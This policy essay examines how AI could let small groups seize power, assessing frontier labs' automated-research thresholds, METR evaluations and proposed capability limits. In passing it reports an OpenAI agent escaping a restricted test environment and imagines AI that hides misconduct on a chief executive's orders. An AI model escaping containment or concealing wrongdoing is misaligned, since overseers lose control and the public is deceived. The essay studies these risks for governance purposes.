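In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and a group of German officers seized Berlin. Workers went on a general strike, senior civil servants refused to take orders, and the central bank wouldn't release money. The coup collapsed within days. In August 1991, commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building for the leaders of a coup in Moscow. Company staff have some of the same power. After thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, the company decided not to renew it.

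People can also leak. Suppose a plot needs 100 participants, each with an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Real plotters choose people they trust, so 0.6% is probably too low, but they would still much rather rely on five people than on a hundred.

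AI workers could in principle refuse illegal orders too, if their developer trained them to. But a hundred copies of one model are less likely than a hundred soldiers to differ in whether they refuse, because the copies all had the same training, so whoever decides how the model responds to such an order decides for the whole workforce.

Davidson and colleagues count an openly loyal AI workforce among their three risk factors for a coup. A government could announce that, for the sake of efficiency, the AI systems in every ministry will answer to the president's office, and then lay off the officials. Opponents would see this happening, as they wouldn't with secret loyalty, but once the officials had gone, nobody would be left inside the ministries to obstruct the president.

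A test of whether AI can do a job would usually give some warning of this, because a ministry then has to buy the systems, change its procedures and dismiss people, and an army also needs robots. Robotics doesn't seem to be speeding up much yet. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic cited only one robotics researcher's estimate, which put the acceleration from AI at about 10%.

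An AI company, by contrast, can put a new model to work on its own research as soon as the model is ready. Its leaders might also need to replace only the people who would object.

### Two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold

The threshold, "Automated R&D in key domains" (R&D is research and development), is in version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was still current in mid-November 2026. So far Anthropic evaluates only AI research, for which it treats either of two tests as sufficient.

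To meet the replacement test, Anthropic's models would have to be able to fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, AI that could replace them for up to $5 billion a year would qualify.

The doubling test concerns the pace of progress, and Anthropic attaches several conditions to it:

- The company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI.
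- This is also twice the fastest pace that the company saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.
- Automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

"Twice as fast" means making two normal years of progress in one year. In the policy's example, a developer normally triples its training computation each year and also makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Together these produce a ninefold "effective scaleup", as if the developer had used nine times as much computation with the old algorithms. Two normal years produce a scaleup of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year.

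**normal year: 3 × 3 = 9**

**doubled pace: 9² = 81**

If computation still only triples, better algorithms have to contribute the remaining factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27. Since 27 is 3³, algorithms would have to improve as much in one year as they normally do in three. Doubling the overall rate of progress therefore means tripling the rate of algorithmic progress, which is the part researchers are responsible for.

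Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to produce the doubled pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so this speedup would take four to nine times as much labor. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra guesses that sustaining the doubled pace takes about ten times as much. She describes this as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring, no matter how many people it hired.

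These numbers depend on a very simple model, as Cotra acknowledges. But if they are even roughly right, a company that meets the doubling test may already be able to do as much research as before with a small fraction of its former staff. A chief executive who wanted to run a secret project could then staff it with a few loyal people.

### How well the threshold fits the danger

Anthropic had power in mind when it wrote this entry. In a passage of its August 2026 risk report quoted by Mowshowitz, it wrote that rapid progress "could change power structures both within and between nations", and gave the example of an authoritarian regime that builds a self-reinforcing lead in AI. A developer's own leadership would be another example, and the industry-wide recommendations attached to the threshold mention insiders up to the chief executive.

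The replacement test describes the loss of the staff check almost exactly, since a company that can replace every researcher doesn't need the consent of any of them. Unfortunately, this means the test is met only once the check is already gone. Its cost limit also makes more sense for a company trying to save money than for someone plotting to take power, who might replace staff with AI at twenty times the price to avoid having witnesses.

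The doubling test comes earlier, but it measures acceleration rather than independence from people. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower still without AI tools. That makes sense if the worry is runaway progress, but in such a case AI could be doing nearly all of the research, and the company's leaders could have stopped depending on most of their staff. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and says that earlier or easier-to-measure ones might be sensible.

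The doubling test also compares Anthropic's pace only with its own past pace. If every developer doubled its pace at once, all of them would meet the test even though none had gained on the others.

### Whether Anthropic has met it

Anthropic's answer changed several times in 2026.

| Date | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic rates catastrophic risk from automated research as very low |
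| August | Anthropic tells the public that AI has accelerated its progress by less than a factor of 2 |
| September 1 | Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.1 accelerates its research in line with current trends |
| November 2 | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR reports that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before |
| November 9 | Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold, but is uncertain |
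| November 10 | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on expected future models |

The February conclusion relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the sample was small, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and that the argument left out large accelerations short of full automation. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since.

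Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models up to July 15. The private version was less confident than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still found a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they hadn't.

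Models still seem some way from passing the replacement test. Anthropic's CoBench benchmark measures how often a model can diagnose the root cause of past technical problems at the company, leaving out those that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Inferring that ability from a CoBench score seems shaky, because diagnosing a known problem is easier than deciding which problem is worth a year's work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that, as of August, Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. The public therefore couldn't use the model that came closest to replacing researchers.

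METR then examined the company's research in October, with access to internal data and staff. It estimated that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times), according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, took the results to show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

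Outsiders will find this hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also cautions that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public case that progress roughly doubled is fairly good, but the case that AI caused most of the doubling depends much more on trusting METR, because its reasons were among the redacted material.

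Anthropic's statements of November 9 and 10 are consistent, because one was about a single model and the other about the company's overall rate of progress. But the difference may affect what Anthropic has to do. The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold, and a declaration about future models might not trigger that duty. The company's promise to delay if it is clearly ahead does cover models it is about to develop. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

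### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had comparable thresholds in their 2025 frameworks, though OpenAI's may change in its current rewrite.

| Developer and level | Test of ability | Test of pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all research staff at up to 5 times the cost | Twice the normal rate, observed or expected |
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving each researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | None |
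| OpenAI, Critical | An agent that surpasses human research scientists | One generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Automate any Google team working to improve AI, at comparable cost | Substantially faster than historical rates |

OpenAI's High level should come well before either of Anthropic's tests, since one assistant per researcher no more than doubles the research workforce. Its Critical level comes much later. A company progressing at three times the normal pace would be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's fivefold requirement. OpenAI also requires the pace to last several months. After three months at five times the normal pace, a company has made 15 months of normal progress. That is a long time to wait if the worry is that the company will leave everyone else behind. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and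 for that reason pairs it with the test of ability.

Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially", so it has to judge when progress is fast enough to meet the threshold. None of the three developers asks whom the automated researchers would obey. A model that reports misconduct to the board would meet these thresholds at the same level of capability as one that hides misconduct on the chief executive's orders.

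### Measuring AI labor

The best-known measure of how much human work AI can do is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR gives models tasks that skilled people have already completed and fits a curve to how the success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model with an eight-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person eight hours, however long the model itself takes.

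In March 2025, METR put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. The measure has since become harder to use. Once a model completes nearly all the available tasks, its horizon is longer than the longest task, and the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. To fix this, METR has to pay experts to spend days or weeks on longer tasks. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) lists research notes on how much such modelling assumptions affect the results.

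The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is closer to the ordinary job market. It uses real freelance projects, such as design and data analysis, and measures whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. When it appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard. That figure is now more than a year old, and models have improved a lot since. But AI was already very useful to software engineers while it still failed at almost every complete freelance job, so a threshold for "automated labor" in general would have given little warning about automated research.

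Output at AI companies is another kind of evidence. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and that AI wrote 80% of the company's code.

If engineers produce eight times as much code, they aren't necessarily doing eight times as much research. A commenter on a post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa considers an engineer who used to spend half their time coding, on projects that each need fixed amounts of coding and other work. Even if coding became instant, the engineer could finish only twice as many projects, and so would produce only twice as much useful code. An eightfold increase must mean that something else changed as well. Perhaps AI also sped up the other work, or engineers now write a lot of code that they once would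 have considered not worth the trouble.

Asking staff directly isn't very reliable either. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic employees of a roughly 12-fold speedup from internal models, close to her own estimate of ten. But in a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. AI has improved a lot since then, but people may not have become much better at judging their own speed.

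These measures all track productivity, but the danger depends on how few people a leader needs. A developer could measure this more directly by having a small team try to train and test a new model from start to finish, with AI doing everything else, and recording how many people it took. If the number fell from 300 one year to 15 the next, that would be a warning even if the pace of progress did not change. A low number would mean less at a startup that has only 15 people and few chips. The test would also require the developer's cooperation, and its leaders might not want outsiders to know how dispensable the staff had become.

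### How many workers a holder would have

A model's score describes one worker. It says nothing about how many copies the holder can run, and this depends on computing power.

Suppose the world's AI chips can together perform 10²³ operations per second, about the peak output of 100 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Rough estimates of the computation in a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If an AI worker as capable as a skilled person needs a similar amount, the number of workers is:

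**AI workers = share of world compute × 10²³ ÷ operations per second per worker**

| Operations per second per worker | With all the compute | With 10% | With 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 1 billion | 100 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The total could be anywhere from 1 million to 10 billion, so this method is a poor way to predict the size of an AI workforce. AI models don't necessarily need as much computation as a brain, chips rarely run at their peak, and developers use many of them for training. But the ratio between two holders of compute is much more certain. If they use the same model equally efficiently, a holder with 10% of the world's compute has ten times as many workers as one with 1%, whichever row is right.

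The number of workers, human or AI, matters more for some routes to power than for others. As Cotra points out, a team of ten doesn't do ten times as much valuable research as one person. Surveillance scales much better. Listening to an hour of conversation a day from each of 10 million citizens would take 1.25 million people working eight-hour days, any of whom might object or talk. About 420,000 copies of an AI system could do it by listening around the clock at normal speed. A ruler with 1% of the world's compute could run more than enough copies in the middle row of the table, but only 10,000 in the bottom row.

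The companies with the most compute may already be able to run far more AI workers than anyone else. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as outside users. If he is anywhere near right, giving the public the same model would close only part of the gap. A company that kept better algorithms to itself would widen the gap further, since halving the compute each worker needs doubles the number of workers it can run.

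Anthropic's replacement test partly accounts for quantity, because a model has to replace the whole research staff at an affordable price. Once a model meets that condition, the test result is the same whether the company can run enough copies for one research department or a hundred.

### Would the warning come early enough?

Anthropic treats the doubling test as an early warning. In the August report, it described the most acute version of the danger as AI research that feeds on itself and produces an effective scaleup of something like 10³ to 10¹⁰ in a year. With the policy's example of a normal ninefold year, 10³ is about three years of progress in one, and 10¹⁰ is about ten and a half. (9 to the power of 3.1 is about 1,000.)

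A doubling is uncomfortably close to the low end of this range. If the true acceleration were at the top of METR's range, around threefold, Anthropic's raw pace would already be near that low end. METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, though Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. The comparison is loose because the ninefold baseline is only an illustration, but the threshold may provide months of warning rather than years.

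The company could also be late to notice. Zinner compares successive versions of its stock market filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had happened before. The decision to count expected progress is therefore an improvement, because benchmark results reflect research the company finished months ago.

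Outsiders notice an acceleration even later. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who studies the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by just 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The public learned of the jump in OpenAI's pretraining results only when the company chose to publish the figures, months after the jump began.

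Neither company was necessarily trying to deceive anyone, but a developer whose leaders wanted to hide their progress could do so more easily than these examples suggest. METR could assess Anthropic only because the company invited it. The test also excludes doublings caused by new chips or new staff, so leaders could attribute a doubling to those, or say they do not expect one.

Anthropic's reporting rules would help a little. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed publicly. But the 30 days begin only after the company makes that determination, and even 30 days would be a long time at the ninefold pace in Davidson's forecast.

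Employees are probably the best safeguard against concealment. Anthropic shares its complete risk reports with at least 200 of them and has promised to protect those who report violations of the policy. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the complete reports. Anthropic narrowed the group because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive, and other staff still get a lightly redacted version. The change is understandable, but fewer people can now tell from the full evidence if the company's leaders are hiding something, at a time when those leaders are coming to need fewer employees.

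## Thresholds that combine several capabilities

Tests of strategy, persuasion, hacking and labor each cover part of what someone would need to take and keep power. Ball (2026) suggests in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that AI could eventually replace the soldiers, officials and taxpayers whose cooperation rulers have needed, with data centers providing the revenue that now comes from wages. A ruler who could replace only the soldiers would still need the consent of officials and taxpayers. AI that is very good at one thing would therefore leave in place some checks that broadly capable AI could remove, which is a reason to look at the tests together.

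Ball writes for a new team at OpenAI that regards concentration of power as the largest long-run category of AI risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for this risk. One natural candidate is a composite threshold, which is triggered by a model's combined abilities in several domains.

### Why breadth can matter more than one skill

Abilities can substitute for one another. A leader who can't hack an army's drones might persuade its officers, or find a legal way to dismiss them. Suppose a plotter has four independent routes to control, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 59% (1 − 0.8⁴), although none looks alarming by itself. That figure is too high for violent attempts, since a plotter whose first attempt fails usually goes to prison. It is more realistic for quiet methods like lobbying, litigation and buying suppliers, which a company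 can pursue at the same time.

Abilities can also reinforce one another. Suppose a plan has four parts that must all succeed, and each has an independent 60% chance. The whole plan works about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). If AI raises one part's chance to 90%, the plan works about 19% of the time. If it raises all four to 90%, the plan works about 66% of the time. Raising all four therefore adds about eight times as much to the plan's chance of success as raising one.

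In both cases, a model could stay below every single-skill threshold and still be enough for the person using it.

### Four rules and three models

Imagine that testers score models from 0 to 100 in four domains.

| Model | Strategy | Persuasion | Cyber | Labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Q | 20 | 20 | 95 | 20 |
| R | 70 | 70 | 70 | 30 |

P is a generalist, Q is a hacking specialist, and R is good at everything except doing people's jobs. The next table applies four kinds of rule to them, including two versions of the weighted index.

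| Rule | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any score above 80 | No | **Yes** | No |
| All scores above 50 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Average above 55 | **Yes** (60) | No (38.75) | **Yes** (60) |
| Weighted index above 55, half the weight on cyber | **Yes** (60) | **Yes** (57.5) | **Yes** (63.3) |
| Weighted index above 55, half the weight on labor | **Yes** (60) | No (32.5) | No (50) |

The "any" rule makes sense if one ability is enough to do the damage. Today's frameworks work roughly this way, because each domain has its own threshold and a model needs to reach only one. The rule suits a danger with a bottleneck, such as growing a pathogen. But it misses P and R, however useful they would be to a government that wanted to get rid of its opponents.

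The "all" rule makes sense only if every ability is indispensable. R doesn't meet it because its labor score is too low, but a president with a loyal civil service doesn't need AI to do clerical work. A developer could also avoid the rule by keeping a single score at 49 while the others rose to 95. Or suppose a company has both R and a second model, S, which scores 70 in labor and 30 in the other three domains. Neither model meets the "all" rule, but together they give the company 70 in every domain. The rule would have to apply to the combined scores of all the models a holder can run, including those it rents from other companies.

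With an average, a point in one domain makes up for a missing point in any other. That is a strong assumption, since being persuasive can't replace the labor needed to patrol a city. Someone who thinks abilities mostly reinforce one another could multiply the four scores and take the fourth root instead. P would still get 60, but R would get about 57 and Q about 30. If R's labor score fell from 30 to 20, its ordinary average would be 57.5, which is above the line, but its fourth root would be about 51, which is below it.

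A weighted index is an average in which some domains count for more than others. P scores 60 whatever the weights are. If the other three domains split the remaining weight equally, Q exceeds 55 only if cyber has more than about 47% of the weight, and R exceeds 55 only if labor has less than 37.5%. So whoever sets the weights decides whether Q and R count as dangerous.

A developer that sets the weights may already know its model's scores and could choose weights that favor it. A regulator would have less of a motive to favor a particular model, but a head of government who wants a certain model might pressure the regulator. Neither would have much data to base the weights on. An insurer can fit the weights in its formulas to thousands of past accidents, but no one has yet taken over a country with AI. Whoever sets the weights must also choose the scales, because a 60 in persuasion and a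 60 in hacking have no common unit. Stretching the hacking scale has the same effect as giving hacking more weight.

Outside experts could set the weights and scales before anyone tests the model, which would at least prevent a developer from adjusting them afterwards. They could also combine two rules, such as "any score above 80, or an average above 55". This would catch P, Q and R, but also many models that pose no threat, so meeting it would be a better reason to investigate a model than to restrict access to it.

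### Training compute as a stand-in for breadth

Lawmakers already use training compute as a crude measure of general capability, since more compute tends to improve many abilities at once. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

California's cut-off of 10²⁶ training operations already looks too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said the cut-off alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported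 the California law, and since June it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Another commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶.

A lower cut-off wouldn't last long either. Reducing it tenfold offsets about two years of progress (3² = 9) if the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as in the estimates that Davidson and colleagues cite. The same reduction offsets about eight months at the 27-fold yearly gain in the worked example for Anthropic's doubling test.

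Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new AI laws were largely based on the assumption that developers would keep making models more capable by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

Reducing the compute needed for training has a mixed effect on the balance of power. backslashN worries that international agreements rely on monitoring large computing clusters, when smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models. That would make a secret project easier to hide, but it would also make it easier for rivals to catch up with the leader, provided that the more efficient algorithms spread. If one company keeps them to itself, it could have a large lead without an unusually large training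 run, and a compute threshold would not detect it.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan would regulate closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people in between, instead of using compute cut-offs. He argues that it is a more important and tractable target. He expects human involvement to remain a bottleneck even after AI can do every well-specified task, and he wants to keep people involved so that they have chances to intervene. A rule against this kind of self-improvement would also protect the people whose cooperation a company's leaders still need, though Narayanan doesn't give that as a reason.

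### General indexes and definitions of general intelligence

An index of test results is closer to a real composite threshold, because it reflects what a finished model can do.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. It can then compare models that never took the same tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. The scale has no natural zero, so a model that scores 140 isn't twice as capable as one that scores 70. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a simpler weighted average of scores on a chosen set of tests.

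Both indexes lean heavily toward coding, science and reasoning, where answers are easy to check. They are reasonable indicators of whether a model could help with research, but they barely measure persuasion or political judgment. A single number also hides the profile behind it. P and R, for example, have different profiles but the same average. Developers also have to revise a threshold tied to an index whenever the index changes. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that Artificial Analysis had just introduced version 5 of its index. A developer that had promised safeguards "at 60" would have had to work out what 60 meant on the new version.

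Other researchers start from a definition of general intelligence and work out what to test. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided it into ten broad abilities, such as knowledge, reasoning, memory and speed, and gave each a tenth of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. The total doesn't show that GPT-5 got zero for storing new long-term memories. This composite is broader than a coding benchmark, but its equal weights describe a well-rounded human mind, and there is no particular reason they should also describe the abilities that help someone take over a country.

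Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, treats general intelligence as a continuum, which suggests that any threshold on it will be somewhat arbitrary. Genewein lists better coordination between AI agents as one possible route from human-level AI to superintelligence. All of these scores could miss progress of that kind. If a company learns to make ten thousand copies of a model work together, it can do much more than before, even though the model's individual score hasn't changed.

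### OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a composite threshold for the whole industry. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes their two principles, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold.

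*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proposed limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would sooner give up on superintelligence than let it take control of the future away from people, and that every leading developer should make the same commitment. They want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that the pause hurt its competitive position.

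They suggested perplexity as a measure and called it their "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the same one eight days earlier.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. A language model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be only part of a word). Testers look at the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If these are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

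**perplexity = (1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)**

Suppose the text is "The court blocked the merger" and two models predict each word after the first.

| Next word | Model A's probability | Model B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| court | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| blocked | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| merger | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Product | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| **Perplexity** | **4** | **2** |

Model A has a perplexity of 4, meaning that its predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among four equally likely words. Model B has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Pretraining loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, about 1.39 for A and 0.69 for B, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

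Predicting text draws on many skills because the text can be about anything. Understanding mathematics or law, for example, helps a model guess the last word of a proof or a legal judgment. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that the measure has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also reflects better algorithms, which a compute cut-off misses. For that reason, one METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considered it much better than compute for pacing AI development, though he wasn't sure it was exactly the right metric.

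But companies can't easily compare their results. Suppose two models each give the four predicted words a combined probability of 1/256, but one splits them into four tokens and the other into eight. The first has a perplexity of 4 and the second 2 (the eighth root of 256), although they predict the text equally well. Measuring uncertainty per character would fix this, but the choice of text matters too. OpenAI used its own code, and Mowshowitz adds that it had only a small amount the models hadn't seen.

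Perplexity levels are also hard to match to specific dangers. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Altman and Brockman did not propose a number for the first limit, and Constantin reports that they also left open who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes thinks the plan amounts to having no limits. That judgment seems premature for an opening proposal, but its terms are not yet definite enough for a company to break.

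### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. He called OpenAI's disclosure "a valuable contribution", published Anthropic's own pretraining losses, and argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks.

Loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison with OpenAI's figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

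| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the more capable o3. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A very good loss is therefore a reason for concern, but a model with a mediocre loss may also be highly capable.

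Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes his argument that a change in training methods could make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker, so developers could evade the limit with almost no downside. A company might, for example, save some of its best data for a later stage of training.

His remaining worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

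These objections seem right but limited. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had about the same pretraining loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of the progress in between, including reasoning models.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this also held for the leading companies, capping perplexity would at most halve their pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, because companies facing a cap would put more effort into everything the cap didn't cover, which would make the slowdown even smaller.

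Kaplan would keep sharing loss figures but wants to base limits on three other measures: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place external auditors inside the companies to check the numbers for models that outsiders can't use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes similar plans and adds data on how the company divides its computing power.

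For power concentration, the most useful parts of Kaplan's plan are the measure of research speed and the auditors. A finished model's score on the Epoch index would still leave out persuasion and political skill, but auditors with access to internal models could notice one company getting far ahead of the others. Kaplan links his plan to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for their own AI research. The wait would slow the growth of a runaway research lead. As Faisal describes the proposal, though, it covers only AI research, so a company's leaders could still ask the model how to persuade a senator.

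### Would agreed limits entrench the leaders?

Several of the companies that would agree on these limits are also the ones furthest ahead, so the limits might protect their position.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has made a version of this objection to compute cut-offs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that a cut-off of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller developers and could give better-funded ones an edge. Legal and testing costs are partly fixed, so they weigh more on small companies. A cost of $10 million a year is half the revenue of a company that takes in $20 million, but only 0.02% for one that takes in $50 billion. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quoted him as saying that a bill written by Anthropic would eventually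 cover most of Silicon Valley.

According to IT之家, McCandlish answers that the lower cut-off might affect Anthropic more than most, since Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals and more of its models would newly fall under the rules. His disclosure also weakens Sacks's claim that 10²⁵ was about a hundred times below what leading models use, which can't be true of most of the year's Claude models. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies directly. California's law reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

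Limits on capability itself raise a different concern. If the leaders decide together when everyone may move on, they can coordinate regularly and could time each new limit to suit themselves. Newcomers would have no say. OpenAI seems aware of the danger in general terms. Its *People must remain in control of the future* says competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman, in remarks backing shared standards and independent auditors, also warned against concentrating AI power among a few entities.

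A good reply is that a limit holds back whoever reaches it first. Suppose a rival is 12 months behind when the leader reaches the limit, and the limit stays fixed for a year. If the leader stops improving altogether, the rival catches up. If the limit covers only perplexity and the leader keeps improving at Ivanov's 52% of the normal pace, the leader makes about six months of progress while the rival makes twelve, so the gap shrinks to about six months. Without a limit, the gap would still be 12 months. But without shared rules, a company that pauses by itself, as OpenAI says it did in September, loses ground to others that may be less careful.

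But the rival needs enough chips and money to reach the limit. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies could spend the wait at the limit finding better ways to train models. If the leader can't use those methods until the limit rises, it could then apply a year's worth of them at once, which would restore much of its old lead.

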